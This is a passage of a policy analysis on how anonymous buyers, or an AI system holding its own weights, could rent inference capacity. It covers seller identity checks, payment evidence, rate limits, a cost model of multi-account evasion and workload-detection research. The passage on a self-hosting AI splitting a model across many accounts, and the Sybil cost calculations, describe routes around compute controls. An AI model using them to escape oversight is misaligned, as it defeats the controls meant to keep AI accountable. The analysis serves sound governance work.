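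Hetzner is more cautious about large first orders. It may hold back or reject an order if the number and value of the products seem too high for a new customer, and it suggests that newcomers start with a cheap server. It also asks people not to register through a VPN, which hides their location, or with a free email address if they can avoid it. Of all these rules, the check on order size is the most useful against an anonymous buyer of inference capacity, because it depends on how much capacity the buyer orders. But it applies to first-time customers, so a patient buyer could avoid it by becoming an established customer first.

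India requires hosting companies to verify their customers' identities, but the United States apparently does not, and many sellers don't verify identities. The Paypers' claim that identity verification has become a regulatory requirement across the hosting industry therefore seems too broad.

Vast.ai lets people rent machines once they have confirmed an email address and added at least $5 of credit. Hyperbolic, which also sells GPU time, has the same requirements (Hyperbolic's *Getting Started*). So does Vultr, a general cloud provider that also rents out GPUs, but customers who register a credit card don't have to deposit anything. Any of the three could presumably ask a new customer for more if something looked wrong.

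Runpod, a GPU cloud, lets new customers start with $10. Its *Billing overview* mentions identity checks only in connection with cryptocurrency. SaladCloud customers can buy between $5 and $10,000 of credit at a time, by card or cryptocurrency, without contacting its sales team, but they have to contact the team to buy more (SaladCloud's *Prepaid Billing*).

Some server companies ask for more. According to *Verifying your account*, Latitude.sh limits what new accounts can do until the customer adds a credit card, on which it places a temporary $5 hold, and completes a further verification step. One option for that step is to upload a document to Stripe Identity, a service of the payment company Stripe. Cherry Servers requires an identity check only from customers who set up automatic payments or top-ups, which suggests it is mainly worried about failed or disputed charges.

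Sellers have a commercial reason to keep sign-up short. In Stripe's account of Runpod, a Runpod representative says users deploy work "in under a minute" and that paying "needs to match that speed". A passport check would probably take longer than everything else the customer has to do.

### What a payment shows, and who loses if it fails

Vultr tells customers that a valid payment method "verifies your identity". It accepts credit and debit cards, PayPal, Alipay and digital currencies, which reveal very different amounts of information about the buyer.

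| Payment | What the seller learns about the buyer | Who usually bears the loss if the payment is fraudulent or never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | A bank issued the card, and the buyer has its details | The seller, once the real cardholder disputes the charge |
| Prepaid card | The card has money on it | The seller, if the card was stolen |
| Invoice | What the credit check found, and which bank account pays | The seller |
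| Promotional credit | Nothing | The seller, which is paying for the service itself |
| Cryptocurrency | Someone controls a wallet | The owner of the coins, if they were stolen |

A payment card gives a seller only indirect evidence of a customer's identity. Banks in most countries have to identify the people who open accounts with them, but they do not pass that information on to the seller. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, may ask the issuing bank to confirm that it issued the card and can authorise a charge. When a customer types in bank account details, DigitalOcean sends two tiny deposits to the account and asks the customer to report the amounts, which proves access to it. Vast.ai does not see its customers' card numbers, which go directly to Stripe (Vast.ai's *Billing*).

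If somebody pays with a stolen card, the real cardholder can dispute the charge, and the bank normally takes the money back from the seller. By then the buyer has already used the accelerators, and the seller cannot take back the output. Stripe's terms also require sellers to reimburse it for fines that arise from their payments, unless Stripe was at fault. Sellers therefore have good reason to check whether a card is stolen. They have much less reason to check who the buyer is if the payment is sound, since even a front company causes no billing problem if it pays on time.

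Asking customers to pay in advance reduces the risk that they leave without paying. According to DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill*, the advance payment depends on the customer's tier, from nothing in the lowest to $4,000 in the highest. Most of the GPU sellers mentioned here sell prepaid credit and stop a customer's machines when it runs out. This works well against unpaid bills, but a buyer with the money can remain as anonymous as before.

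Prepaid cards are weaker evidence of identity than ordinary cards, since shops sell some of them for cash. Runpod accepts them but advises customers to deposit at least $100 at a time. Invoicing provides stronger evidence, because a seller that bills after the work is done is lending money and has a financial reason to find out who the customer is. This largely matches the public interest in accounts having accountable owners. Runpod offers invoicing for transactions above $5,000. Customers must arrange it with the sales team and can then pay by credit card or bank transfer.

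A seller learns nothing about a buyer's finances from promotional credit. Some people open many accounts to collect it, so a seller that offers it has to worry about duplicate accounts even if it isn't concerned about misuse.

Cryptocurrency protects sellers unusually well from losing a payment after they receive it. SaladCloud tells customers that settled crypto payments cannot be reversed or refunded, and Vast.ai does not refund credit bought with crypto. Sellers therefore have little financial reason to investigate buyers who pay this way, even though a wallet reveals less about its owner than a bank card does. Opening a wallet also requires no identity document, so software can have one.

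Payment processors sometimes do some of the identity checks that providers don't. Runpod tells customers to complete any required identity checks before their first crypto payment, and elsewhere recommends opening an account with the exchange Crypto.com and completing whatever checks it requires. The processor then holds the identity record, so an investigator would have to get it from there. SaladCloud takes payments from a customer's own wallet through a service run by Coinbase, a large crypto exchange. It asks for a billing address to calculate tax.

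None of these payments proves that the person paying is the one using the machines. On Vast.ai, for example, customers can transfer credit to another user if they know that user's email address.

### Errors in a million sign-ups

iDenfy reports that its identity checks are 99.8% accurate, according to The Paypers. It is tempting to conclude that the check will almost always be right when it refuses someone. Suppose a seller receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, of which 1,000 come from people using false identities, and its check is wrong 0.2% of the time in each direction. The check refuses 998 of the bad applicants and accepts two. It also refuses 0.2% of the 999,000 honest applicants, or 1,998 people. About two thirds of the people it refuses have done nothing wrong.

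In general, the share of refusals that are correct is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)r]

where b is the share of applicants who are bad, a is the rate at which the check accepts bad applicants, and r is the rate at which it refuses honest ones. In the example, this comes to one third. If there were only 100 bad applicants in the million, it would be below 5%, with exactly the same check. The rarer the fraud, the less a refusal means.

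Human reviewers would also need about 1,000 hours to check the 2,996 refused applicants, at the 20 minutes each that Commerce allowed for an identity check. A seller that skips the review saves the labor costs but loses almost 2,000 honest customers. It may well accept that loss, and it does not bear the harm to the applicants themselves.

The example is also generous, because it assumes that errors are equally likely in each direction, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. If 1,000 of a million applicants were bad, a check that approved everyone would be right 99.9% of the time, beating iDenfy's figure. Another could accept all 1,000 bad applicants, refuse 1,000 honest ones, and still be 99.8% accurate. To judge a check, a seller needs to know both how often it accepts fakes and how often it refuses genuine people. The seller also needs to know which fakes the vendor tested, because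 results on crude printouts are a poor guide to results on good forgeries.

If all 1,000 bad applicants tried to pass the selfie step with a screen or printout, the median liveness system in the earlier government test would have let through about 20 of them, and the worst about 880.

With a 0.2% error rate and independent attempts, allowing a second try would reduce the number of honest people refused from 1,998 to about four and raise the number of bad applicants accepted from two to about four. But attempts are often not independent. Someone with a blurry photo will probably succeed the second time, while someone whose type of document confuses the software will probably fail again. A forger whose document fooled the software once may be able to use the same design repeatedly.

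The Paypers reports that iDenfy does not charge for rejected verifications, so Hetzner does not pay to check people it turns away. But iDenfy also earns nothing from a refusal, which may give it an incentive to approve fakes. That incentive may be small, since a vendor that approved too many would risk losing the contract, but a seller would do well to measure the results itself.

All of these figures concern people who use false identities. Even a perfect check would accept someone who shows their real passport and then misuses the account.

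### Privacy and exclusion

Users objected to Anthropic's checks partly because of Persona, whose investors include a fund run by Peter Thiel. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which supplies surveillance technology to US immigration authorities. Earlier in 2026, the messaging platform Discord had tried Persona for age checks. Biometric Update reports that researchers then found code for Persona's user interface exposed on servers authorised for US government use. Persona fixed the problem, denied working with federal agencies and described the concerns of Discord's users as "conspiracies". Discord apologised for not explaining the test and dropped Persona. The exposed code does not show that anyone's documents leaked, but its discovery did little to reassure users.

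Unlike a password, some of the data is also hard to replace if it leaks. SC Media reports that Anthropic's new policy covers the ID, the selfie and a facial geometry template, which is a numerical description of a person's face.

Anthropic says that it asks for the minimum needed to verify someone, encrypts the data, does not train models on it, and does not share it for marketing. Persona's contract limits it to providing verification and preventing fraud. These are reasonable protections against misuse by Anthropic or Persona, but they protect less against theft. Because Persona holds the documents, a break-in at Anthropic would not directly expose them. But Persona also works for OpenAI and the games platform Roblox, so a break-in there could affect customers of several companies. Anthropic also collects documents for appeals, as Discord did. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that attackers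 had breached an outside support contractor and might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age.

Other people cannot pass the check at all. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse expired documents and digital ones, including the mobile driving licences that some American states issue. Each accepts documents only from certain countries, though Anthropic says its list includes most. Anthropic's earlier instructions allowed a phone or a computer with a webcam, but it now tells applicants to have a phone with a camera ready. According to Paravision, a vendor that did well in the Department of Homeland Security's tests and sells a passive system, the department found that some active liveness systems made more errors with older users.

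In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a solo developer says the check rejected a Taiwanese identity card because the name on it was in Chinese and the account name was in English. The developer changed the account to match the English name on a passport, but the system did not allow another attempt. This is one person's account of a dispute, though it fits OpenAI's stated policy that support staff cannot overrule a verification result or explain it in detail. For Daybreak, OpenAI currently allows neither retries nor appeals. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a form for people who still can't get through. In *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Forrester expects Anthropic to have trouble defending the fairness of its appeals process to a very large number of users.

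The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest when the check controls access to something dangerous. Banks and hospitals already require strong proof of identity for some transactions, and Forrester sees Anthropic's policy as a sign that some uses of AI now belong in the same category. It thinks verification will help the company trace what users do and deter some hackers. Forrester sees no need for a strong identity check when someone asks for a summary of a football team's tactics. OpenAI roughly follows this principle when it asks for more verification from people who want fewer cybersecurity refusals.

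Identity checks can also drive away honest customers who could pass them. flow.swiss' *Building a trusted Cloud Platform* says the Swiss cloud company's document-and-selfie check might deter some of these customers, though the company expects most to welcome the added security. Forrester predicts that some users will switch to AI companies that don't check identities, or run a model themselves. For now, those who run a model on rented machines can find several sellers that require only an email address and a few dollars.

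## Usage limits and the capacity they leave open

Usage limits usually prevent a new customer from buying as much capacity as she could pay for, even where sign-up is easy. A rate limit caps how fast an account can use a service, a quota caps how much it can have at once, and a spending cap limits how much it can spend in a period, usually a month.

An account can reach one limit while staying well within another. A customer with a rate limit of a million tokens per minute and a monthly spending cap of $500 can reach the cap within a few hours and then has to wait until the next month. Anthropic and OpenAI set their limits for whole organisations, so creating more API keys adds no capacity. A customer who wants more has to request a higher limit, qualify for one over time, or open accounts that appear to belong to other customers.

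### How a token bucket works

Anthropic enforces its rate limits with an algorithm called a token bucket. Morph (2026), a vendor of AI coding tools, explains that each account has a bucket that holds at most one minute's allowance. The bucket refills at a constant rate, and each request takes out what it uses. When the bucket is empty, the API rejects further requests until it has refilled enough.

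Suppose the limit is 600,000 tokens per minute, so that the bucket refills at 10,000 tokens per second. A customer who has been idle can use 600,000 tokens at once, and five seconds later she has another 50,000. If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at r tokens per minute, the most she can use in t minutes is

B + rt

Over an hour this comes to 36.6 million tokens, less than 2% of which come from the initial burst. Over weeks the burst hardly matters, and an account's capacity is essentially its rate limit multiplied by the time. Enforcement can be stricter over short intervals. Anthropic, for example, warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one request per second.

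A customer can also process more tokens than the published limit suggests. Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately, and it normally doesn't count input cached from an earlier request. In its example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute can process 10 million per minute if 80% of them are cached.

OpenAI also restricts how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Its rule of thumb is that customers who have reached 1 million input tokens per minute should increase by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 10 million takes about an hour and a half. This protects OpenAI's servers but would not hinder a buyer who plans to use the API for months.

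### The published limits of two model APIs

The limits below come from Anthropic's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Rate limits* as of late November 2026, and apply to Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models. Anthropic does not label its three sets of per-minute limits, but presumably the lowest belongs to the lowest tier. The last column assumes an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens. Real prices range from a few cents to tens of dollars.

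| Seller and tier | How a customer qualifies | Tokens per minute | Monthly spending cap | Average tokens per minute if the customer spends the whole cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Build | $5 of credit bought in total | 1 million | $500 | 5,800 |
| OpenAI, Launch | $100 of credit | 4 million | $5,000 | 58,000 |
| OpenAI, Grow | $500 of credit | 40 million | $200,000 | 2.3 million |
| Anthropic, Start | Usage history and account standing | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 | 5,800 |
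| Anthropic, Build | The same | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 | 12,000 |
| Anthropic, Scale | The same | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 | 2.3 million |

For anyone who wants steady capacity, the spending cap matters much more than the rate limit. At $2 per million tokens, a customer in OpenAI's lowest paid tier could run at the full rate limit for just over four hours a month before reaching the cap. In the top tier, the $200,000 monthly cap would last about 42 hours.

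Customers can easily move up to higher limits. OpenAI upgrades an organisation automatically once it has bought enough credit. The top tier requires $500, which the customer can spend on tokens. Anthropic also moves customers up automatically, and they can ask for an earlier increase. It may start new organisations in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which it describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention, but these limits also rise automatically as the organisation builds a history. Customers who need more than Anthropic's top tier have to talk to its sales staff. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* lets enterprise customers buy capacity in advance, on top of their rate limits, also through a sales team.

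OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their limits considerably. OpenAI raised the entry-level limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute in September 2025, according to Willison's *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. At the time, Anthropic's highest published tier allowed 2 million input and 400,000 output tokens per minute, which is now its lowest set of limits. In late September 2026, a customer had to pay OpenAI $1,000 to qualify for the $200,000 monthly cap, and the $5 tier had a cap of $100. Two months later, OpenAI had halved the payment required for the top tier and raised the lowest tier's cap fivefold.

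### GPU quotas at a large cloud

AWS is much stricter with new customers who want GPUs. It sets quotas by account, region and machine family, measured in virtual processors (vCPUs), the units of ordinary computing power in a rented machine. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, lists a default quota of zero for the families with Nvidia GPUs and for those with Amazon's own Trainium accelerators. By default, a new customer there can start a small ordinary server but not one with a GPU.

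AWS raises quotas automatically as customers use more, and customers can also ask for an increase. AWS says it reviews every such request for its rented machines and asks for a separate one for each region. A machine with eight H100s has 192 vCPUs, so a customer who wanted 400 of these GPUs in one region would have to request a quota of 9,600 vCPUs. That request gives AWS a good opportunity to ask who the customer is before supplying the GPUs.

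Google Cloud sets GPU quotas by model and region. It also sets a global quota for all GPUs, which prevents a new customer from combining small allowances across regions. These quotas may grow with use.

### What sellers built the limits for

OpenAI says its rate limits are meant to stop people from flooding the API with requests, give everyone fair access, and manage the load on its servers. Anthropic sets limits to reduce unintentional overspending and share resources fairly, and also mentions misuse. AWS says quotas on new accounts help customers increase their activity gradually and make large, unexpected bills less likely. AWS's *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* describes quotas as a guardrail against accidentally setting up more machines than a customer needs.

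OpenAI's example of the abuse that rate limits address is an attacker who tries to overload the service. A rate limit does not solve the problem of a customer who pays on time, sends requests at a steady rate and uses the output to do serious harm.

Usage limits rise the way they do because they protect sellers from unpaid bills and ration scarce chips. A customer who has paid several bills is less likely to default, so the seller can let her spend more. A shell account that pays its bills can get the same increase. A seller with more chips has less need to ration them and would have little business reason to keep limits low. A limit meant to keep capacity from anonymous people would have to depend on whether the seller had identified an accountable owner, regardless of how much the customer had spent.

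Sellers could require an identity check for one of their higher tiers without building much else, since they already have tiers, meters and a way to refuse requests. OpenAI already advises businesses that use its API to do something similar, by setting a limit for each of their users and considering a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

### How many GPUs a sum of money buys

A thief used up about $600,000 of API credits with one stolen key, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Spread over 21 days, that is about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour, which would pay for about 400 GPUs running day and night at $3 an hour each.

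The $3 an hour is reasonable for an H100, but prices vary widely. An H100 rented for close to $3 an hour in August, up from just under $2 in January, according to figures from the price tracker Silicon Data cited in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Nebius, a specialist GPU cloud, has charged $4.50 for an H100 and $8.50 for the newer B200 since October (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*). Google Cloud charged about $11.06 for an H100 in July, according to IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). At the low end, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median of $1.60 in November for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023 that mixes H100s and H200s with weaker models.

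| Price per GPU-hour | Example | GPUs that $1,190 an hour keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | Sarı's median for chips from 2020 to 2023 | 740 |
| $3.00 | H100, roughly the market price in August | 400 |
| $4.50 | H100 at Nebius | 260 |
| $8.50 | B200 at Nebius | 140 |
| $11.06 | H100 at Google Cloud | 110 |

Price indexes disagree considerably, but rents have clearly risen. Silicon Data put the B200 at just under $5 in January, while Ornn's index, cited by Tunguz (2026), put it at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents were up 35% since January on Ornn's data.

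Buyers with enough money may also find no GPUs to rent. In early September, a Chinese customer offered 100,000 yuan per server per month for a three-month H100 rental and found none, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*. The offer was well above the highest rent in the company's index, which later reached 87,000 yuan. Google Cloud warns customers that a quota does not reserve any machines. An anonymous buyer of 400 GPUs has to compete with companies that sign long contracts, and for now the shortage may limit her more than any identity check.

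METR's thief got model output and no GPUs, and the dollar value of that output doesn't convert neatly into GPUs. A developer's API price has to cover training, staff, idle machines and profit, and a developer whose model nobody else can offer can charge whatever customers will pay. But a large seller fills each GPU with requests from many customers at once, while someone who rents a GPU pays for every hour, busy or not. A seller may also have several prices for the same model. For example, Anthropic charges half price for requests sent in batches, according to Classmethod's *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*.

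If a model is available both on a rented GPU and through an API, the $3 that rents one GPU for an hour would instead buy 1.5 million API tokens at $2 per million. Renting is therefore cheaper only if the GPU produces more than about 420 tokens per second, averaged over every hour the buyer pays for. A buyer with constant work and good engineers may achieve that, but an occasional user probably won't.

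### How many accelerators one copy needs

Holding the weights of a large model takes several accelerators, because they have to fit in memory. An H100 has 80 GB, a B200 has 192 GB by Tunguz's figure, and IntuitionLabs gives 141 GB for the H200, which sits between them. A rough minimum number of accelerators for one copy is

1.2 × P × b / M, rounded up

where P is the number of parameters (individual weights) in billions, b is the number of bytes used to store each one, and M is the memory of one accelerator in GB. The factor of 1.2 is an assumption that leaves some room for the text the model is working on. Long documents or many simultaneous users need more.

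DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters, most of which DeepSeek published at one byte each. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Users can compress the weights to half a byte per parameter, with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Bytes per parameter | H100s | H200s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion | 1 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
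| 671 billion | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Sellers usually rent out these GPUs in machines of eight, so an uncompressed DeepSeek-V3 would take two H100 machines or one H200 machine. At $3 per GPU-hour, the two H100 machines cost about $1,150 a day. The 400 GPUs from the earlier calculation would hold 25 copies of the model at 16 GPUs each. Each copy can answer many requests at the same time, so 25 copies could do the computer work of far more than 25 people.

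If an AI system that holds its own weights were about this size, a limit of two or three H100s per account would keep it from running even one copy unless it could split the model across accounts, which would be slow. A limit of 16 would let it run one copy in every account it managed to open.

### An illustrative model of many accounts

Low limits push a determined buyer to open more accounts. Ansari's list of threats from users includes "distributed Sybil queries", in which one person sends requests through many accounts that seem unrelated. A simple model, using round numbers chosen for illustration, shows how much this would add to the buyer's costs.

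Suppose a buyer wants capacity D, in tokens per minute, for a time T. Each account has a rate limit L, and the seller closes it after an average time s, which is no longer than T. The buyer needs D/L accounts at any moment and has to replace them about T/s times, so in total she uses about

(D / L) × (T / s)

accounts. If opening an account costs a, the accounts cost a times this number.

Suppose a buyer wants D = 10 million tokens per minute for T = 90 days. Each account is limited to L = 500,000 tokens per minute, lasts s = nine days and costs a = $50. She needs 20 accounts at a time and replaces them every nine days, so she uses 200 accounts, which cost $10,000. Over the 90 days she uses about 1.3 trillion tokens, which cost $2.6 million at $2 per million, so the accounts add about 0.4% to her token bill. She spends $1,200 an hour on tokens, the same as renting 400 GPUs at $3 an hour each.

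The reason is that each account is worth so much to her before it closes. At 500,000 tokens per minute and $2 per million tokens, an account uses $1 of output every minute. Nine days are 12,960 minutes, so it delivers about $13,000 of output for a $50 cost of entry. An account would have to cost about $13,000 to double the bill. In general, the accounts add a fraction

a / (pLs)

to the token bill, where p is the price of one token. D and T have dropped out of this expression, so a buyer who wants ten times the capacity needs ten times as many accounts but pays the same percentage extra.

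The model's crude assumptions mostly favour the buyer. It assumes that she replaces closed accounts at once, that heavy use does not make a seller close an account sooner, and that closing one account never helps the seller find her others. In practice, how long bad accounts survive depends on the seller's screening. But the model also assumes a single seller. A buyer who used five sellers with similar limits would need the same number of accounts in total, and each seller would see only a fifth of them.

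Spending caps can greatly change the number of accounts a buyer needs. With a cap of $500 a month, an account in the example would reach its limit after a little more than eight hours. The buyer would need about 5,200 accounts, at a cost of $260,000, or 10% of her token bill. With a cap of $200,000 and a rate limit high enough for one account to carry all her traffic, she would need only 13 accounts, used one after another. These are the caps for OpenAI's lowest and highest paid tiers, and a customer moves from the lowest to the highest by buying $495 more credit. For this kind of buyer, the requirement for moving up a tier matters more than any limit within a tier.

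### Changing the limit, the price and the lifetime

A seller could raise the buyer's costs by lowering the limit, making accounts more expensive to open, or closing bad accounts sooner. In the model, a tenfold change in any one of these has the same effect on cost.

| Change to the example | Accounts used in 90 days | Cost of accounts | Addition to the token bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | $10,000 | 0.4% |
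| Limit of 50,000 tokens per minute | 2,000 | $100,000 | 4% |
| $500 to open an account | 200 | $100,000 | 4% |
| Account closes after 22 hours | 2,000 | $100,000 | 4% |
| All of these together | 20,000 | $10 million | 390% |

To double the bill with one change, the seller would have to go as far as cutting the limit to about 1,900 tokens per minute or closing each account within 50 minutes. Moderate changes to the limit, the time accounts stay open and the price of a new account work much better together because their effects multiply. A seller that tightens its limits but lets anyone open another account for $50 gets little in return for the inconvenience it causes.

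Lowering the limit to 50,000 tokens per minute means the buyer has to run 200 accounts at once instead of 20. This gives the seller many more chances to notice that the accounts behave alike, an effect the cost column doesn't show.

The cost of opening an account includes the buyer's time, any documents or phone numbers she has to obtain, and whatever credit is left when the seller closes the account. The $50 is a guess, and measured prices of false accounts vary with the checks they have passed. Identity checks raise this cost, and OpenAI's rule that one person can verify only one organisation probably raises it more than the document check does. A deposit that customers lose if they break the rules would help a little. At $1,000 per account, it would add $200,000 in the example, or about 8%, and honest customers would get it back. But it would be a heavy burden for students, and a seller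 that closed an account by mistake would keep an innocent person's money.

Closing bad accounts sooner harms honest customers only if the seller also closes some of theirs. That is a risk because a new account with sudden heavy traffic could be a front for someone else or a start-up whose product has just become popular, and a seller that reacts within an hour has little evidence to tell them apart.

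The percentages matter only to buyers who are sensitive to price. A company that resells cheap access would find a 10% surcharge painful, but someone with a few million dollars and a strong reason to stay anonymous might accept paying double. Software that buys for itself may have the money but lack something an account requires, such as a face or a company registration. In that case, a dollar figure badly understates the obstacle.

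### What lower limits would cost honest customers

A limit of 1,900 tokens per minute would make most model APIs useless. It allows roughly 1,400 words a minute for the prompt and answer combined, which is too few to summarise a long report. OpenAI's old limit of 30,000 was about sixteen times higher, but a developer in the OpenAI forum thread *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini API rate limits are now more than doubled* complained that single calls still fail at that level and that customers can end up paying for work that stops halfway.

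Quotas of zero also turn away people with small needs. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with a Korean text-to-speech project wanted one small GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month, at an expected cost of $35 to $140. The global quota was zero, the form only allowed a new value "between 0 and 0", and an automatic reply rejected a request made another way. miend, in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, describes similar refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff said they could do nothing for a personal project outside an organisation. Two complaints do not show how common this is, but neither customer wanted close to a dangerous amount of capacity. The Korean project would have run on a T4 or an L4, whereas one compressed copy of DeepSeek-V3 would need 17 L4s with 24 GB each.

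A low spending cap hurts small customers less than a low rate limit does, since they often need a lot of tokens for a minute and then none for hours. Suppose a seller let unverified accounts use a million tokens per minute but spend no more than $500 a month. A student could still send the model a whole book, but a buyer who wanted ten million tokens per minute around the clock would need thousands of accounts. The cap would hurt growing businesses most. Anthropic, for example, stops serving a customer who reaches the cap until the first day of the next month, unless the customer moves to a higher tier. If moving up required an identity check, a small company whose app became popular on the tenth would have to pass the check quickly or leave its users without service for three weeks.

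## Screening accounts after sign-up

A spending cap applies to every unverified customer, including a small company whose app has just become popular. Account screening lets a seller pick out accounts by their activity after sign-up without restricting the others.

Screening continues for as long as an account is open, so it can flag a customer whose documents were perfect. It examines the account's whole record and compares it with other accounts, whereas a content filter, such as one that blocks requests for malicious code, examines only one prompt and one answer. Of the two, only screening is likely to reveal that one buyer is behind many accounts, as in the 2026 campaigns to copy models by collecting their answers.

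### What sellers look for

Most signals fall into a few kinds. Several accounts may share payment details or a device, or be active at the same times. Traffic may come from a network or country that doesn't fit the stated customer. Usage may not match the purpose the customer gave.

Sellers already hold much of this information, including customers' time zones, browser languages and cookies, according to the privacy policies that Heim and colleagues reviewed. Egan and Heim propose making providers responsible for detecting when one entity poses as several customers. They think providers probably do some of this already, to stop people from getting around their terms.

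None of these signals proves much alone. Colleagues share an office network, and a web agency may pay for thirty clients with one card. A seller therefore has to combine them and decide how much suspicion justifies a closer look.

Checking usage against a customer's stated purpose is difficult. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that customers declare their line of business and intended workloads, and that auditors compare these with company registries and annual reports. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a determined buyer can set up a front company in a business that plausibly needs a lot of computing. Their example of a warning sign is a biology lab with unusually high use, but many biologists now have legitimate reasons to use a lot of GPUs, so this sign could easily flag the wrong customers.

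### Model APIs and rented machines

Sellers of model output have far more to screen than sellers of machine time.

| | Model API | Rented machine |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tokens in every request | Accelerators and hours |
| Pattern | Time of each request, model used, region that served it | Power draw, how busy the chips are, volume of network traffic |
| Content | Prompts and responses, unless the seller keeps none | Normally nothing |
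| Source | Account and network address behind each request | Account and addresses used to log in or connect |

Ansari finds that all four API sellers in his survey count cached tokens and hidden "reasoning" tokens separately from ordinary ones. These counts give a seller a fairly detailed profile of an account before anyone reads a prompt. The region recorded for a request is where the seller admitted and routed it, which may not be where the chip is.

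Usage volume is worth screening for its own sake because models often perform better when they generate more text per problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A buyer with a lot of inference capacity may therefore have a more capable system than the model's name suggests.

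Some API sellers could also screen accounts without reading customers' text. Many large models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and the pattern of choices differs between, say, coding and recalling facts. Ansari thinks sellers could log these patterns within two or three years. However, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites research that reconstructed users' text from the choice of experts. The patterns may therefore need almost as much protection as the prompts, and logging them may not satisfy customers who don't want their prompts kept.

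A seller has to infer what a customer is running on a rented machine from its physical effects. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers, who often already collected readings of these effects to improve their services. They expected a very large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A machine that serves a chatbot to the public would show a quite different pattern.

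### Telling inference from other work

Researchers have mostly tried to detect secret training, because most proposed rules concern training. In April 2026, Ansari noted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Several papers have since tested detection more thoroughly.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs provide without slowing down, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs, and the rest were other work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged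 3.06% of the non-training work.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The result is unusually relevant to buyers of inference capacity because the classifier treats inference as a separate category. However, the test covered one card, and someone would have to fit a probe to every GPU. That might be worthwhile for an inspector who doesn't trust a data centre's owner, since the owner could forge the chip's own readings. A cloud company needs a probe less if it controls the machine's underlying software and the customer does not.

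*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from a whole facility's power draw. About once a second, large training runs repeat a cycle in which the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. The detector tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In five-minute recordings, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a 1% false alarm rate. However, all the recordings were simulated, and one workload used 90% of the simulated facility's AI power, so a seller with hundreds of small customers in a building would probably have to meter them separately.

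These methods would do little against a buyer who misuses an already trained model. Even a perfect classifier would show only that someone with 400 GPUs was running inference, as many lawful customers do. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as an open question whether sellers' data could show that an inference workload involves malicious hacking.

A buyer of inference would also have nothing to disguise, because her workload already looks ordinary. The 20 families of evasion that Rahman and Tajdari tried all made training look like something else, and the classifier caught 43–87% of the hardest unfamiliar cases. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise required 93–267% more computing to train an equally good model.

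*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector built without examples of model training, evasion or non-AI work. It presumably learns what the declared work looks like and flags departures from it. This would suit a seller that wants to check a customer's stated purpose.

### Adding up a customer's computing

A seller that cannot tell what a customer is running can still measure how much computing the customer uses. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Avellar and Grunewald give the formula for one job:

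operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a job reaches. The seller adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the total against the accelerator-hours on the bill. If the seller has no utilisation readings, it can assume a standard value or estimate utilisation from power draw.

Suppose a customer runs two jobs on H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

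| Job | H100s | Active time | Utilisation | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main service | 400 | 90 days | 34% | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |
| Experiments | 64 | 10 days | 50% | 0.03 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | | | 1.09 × 10²⁴ |

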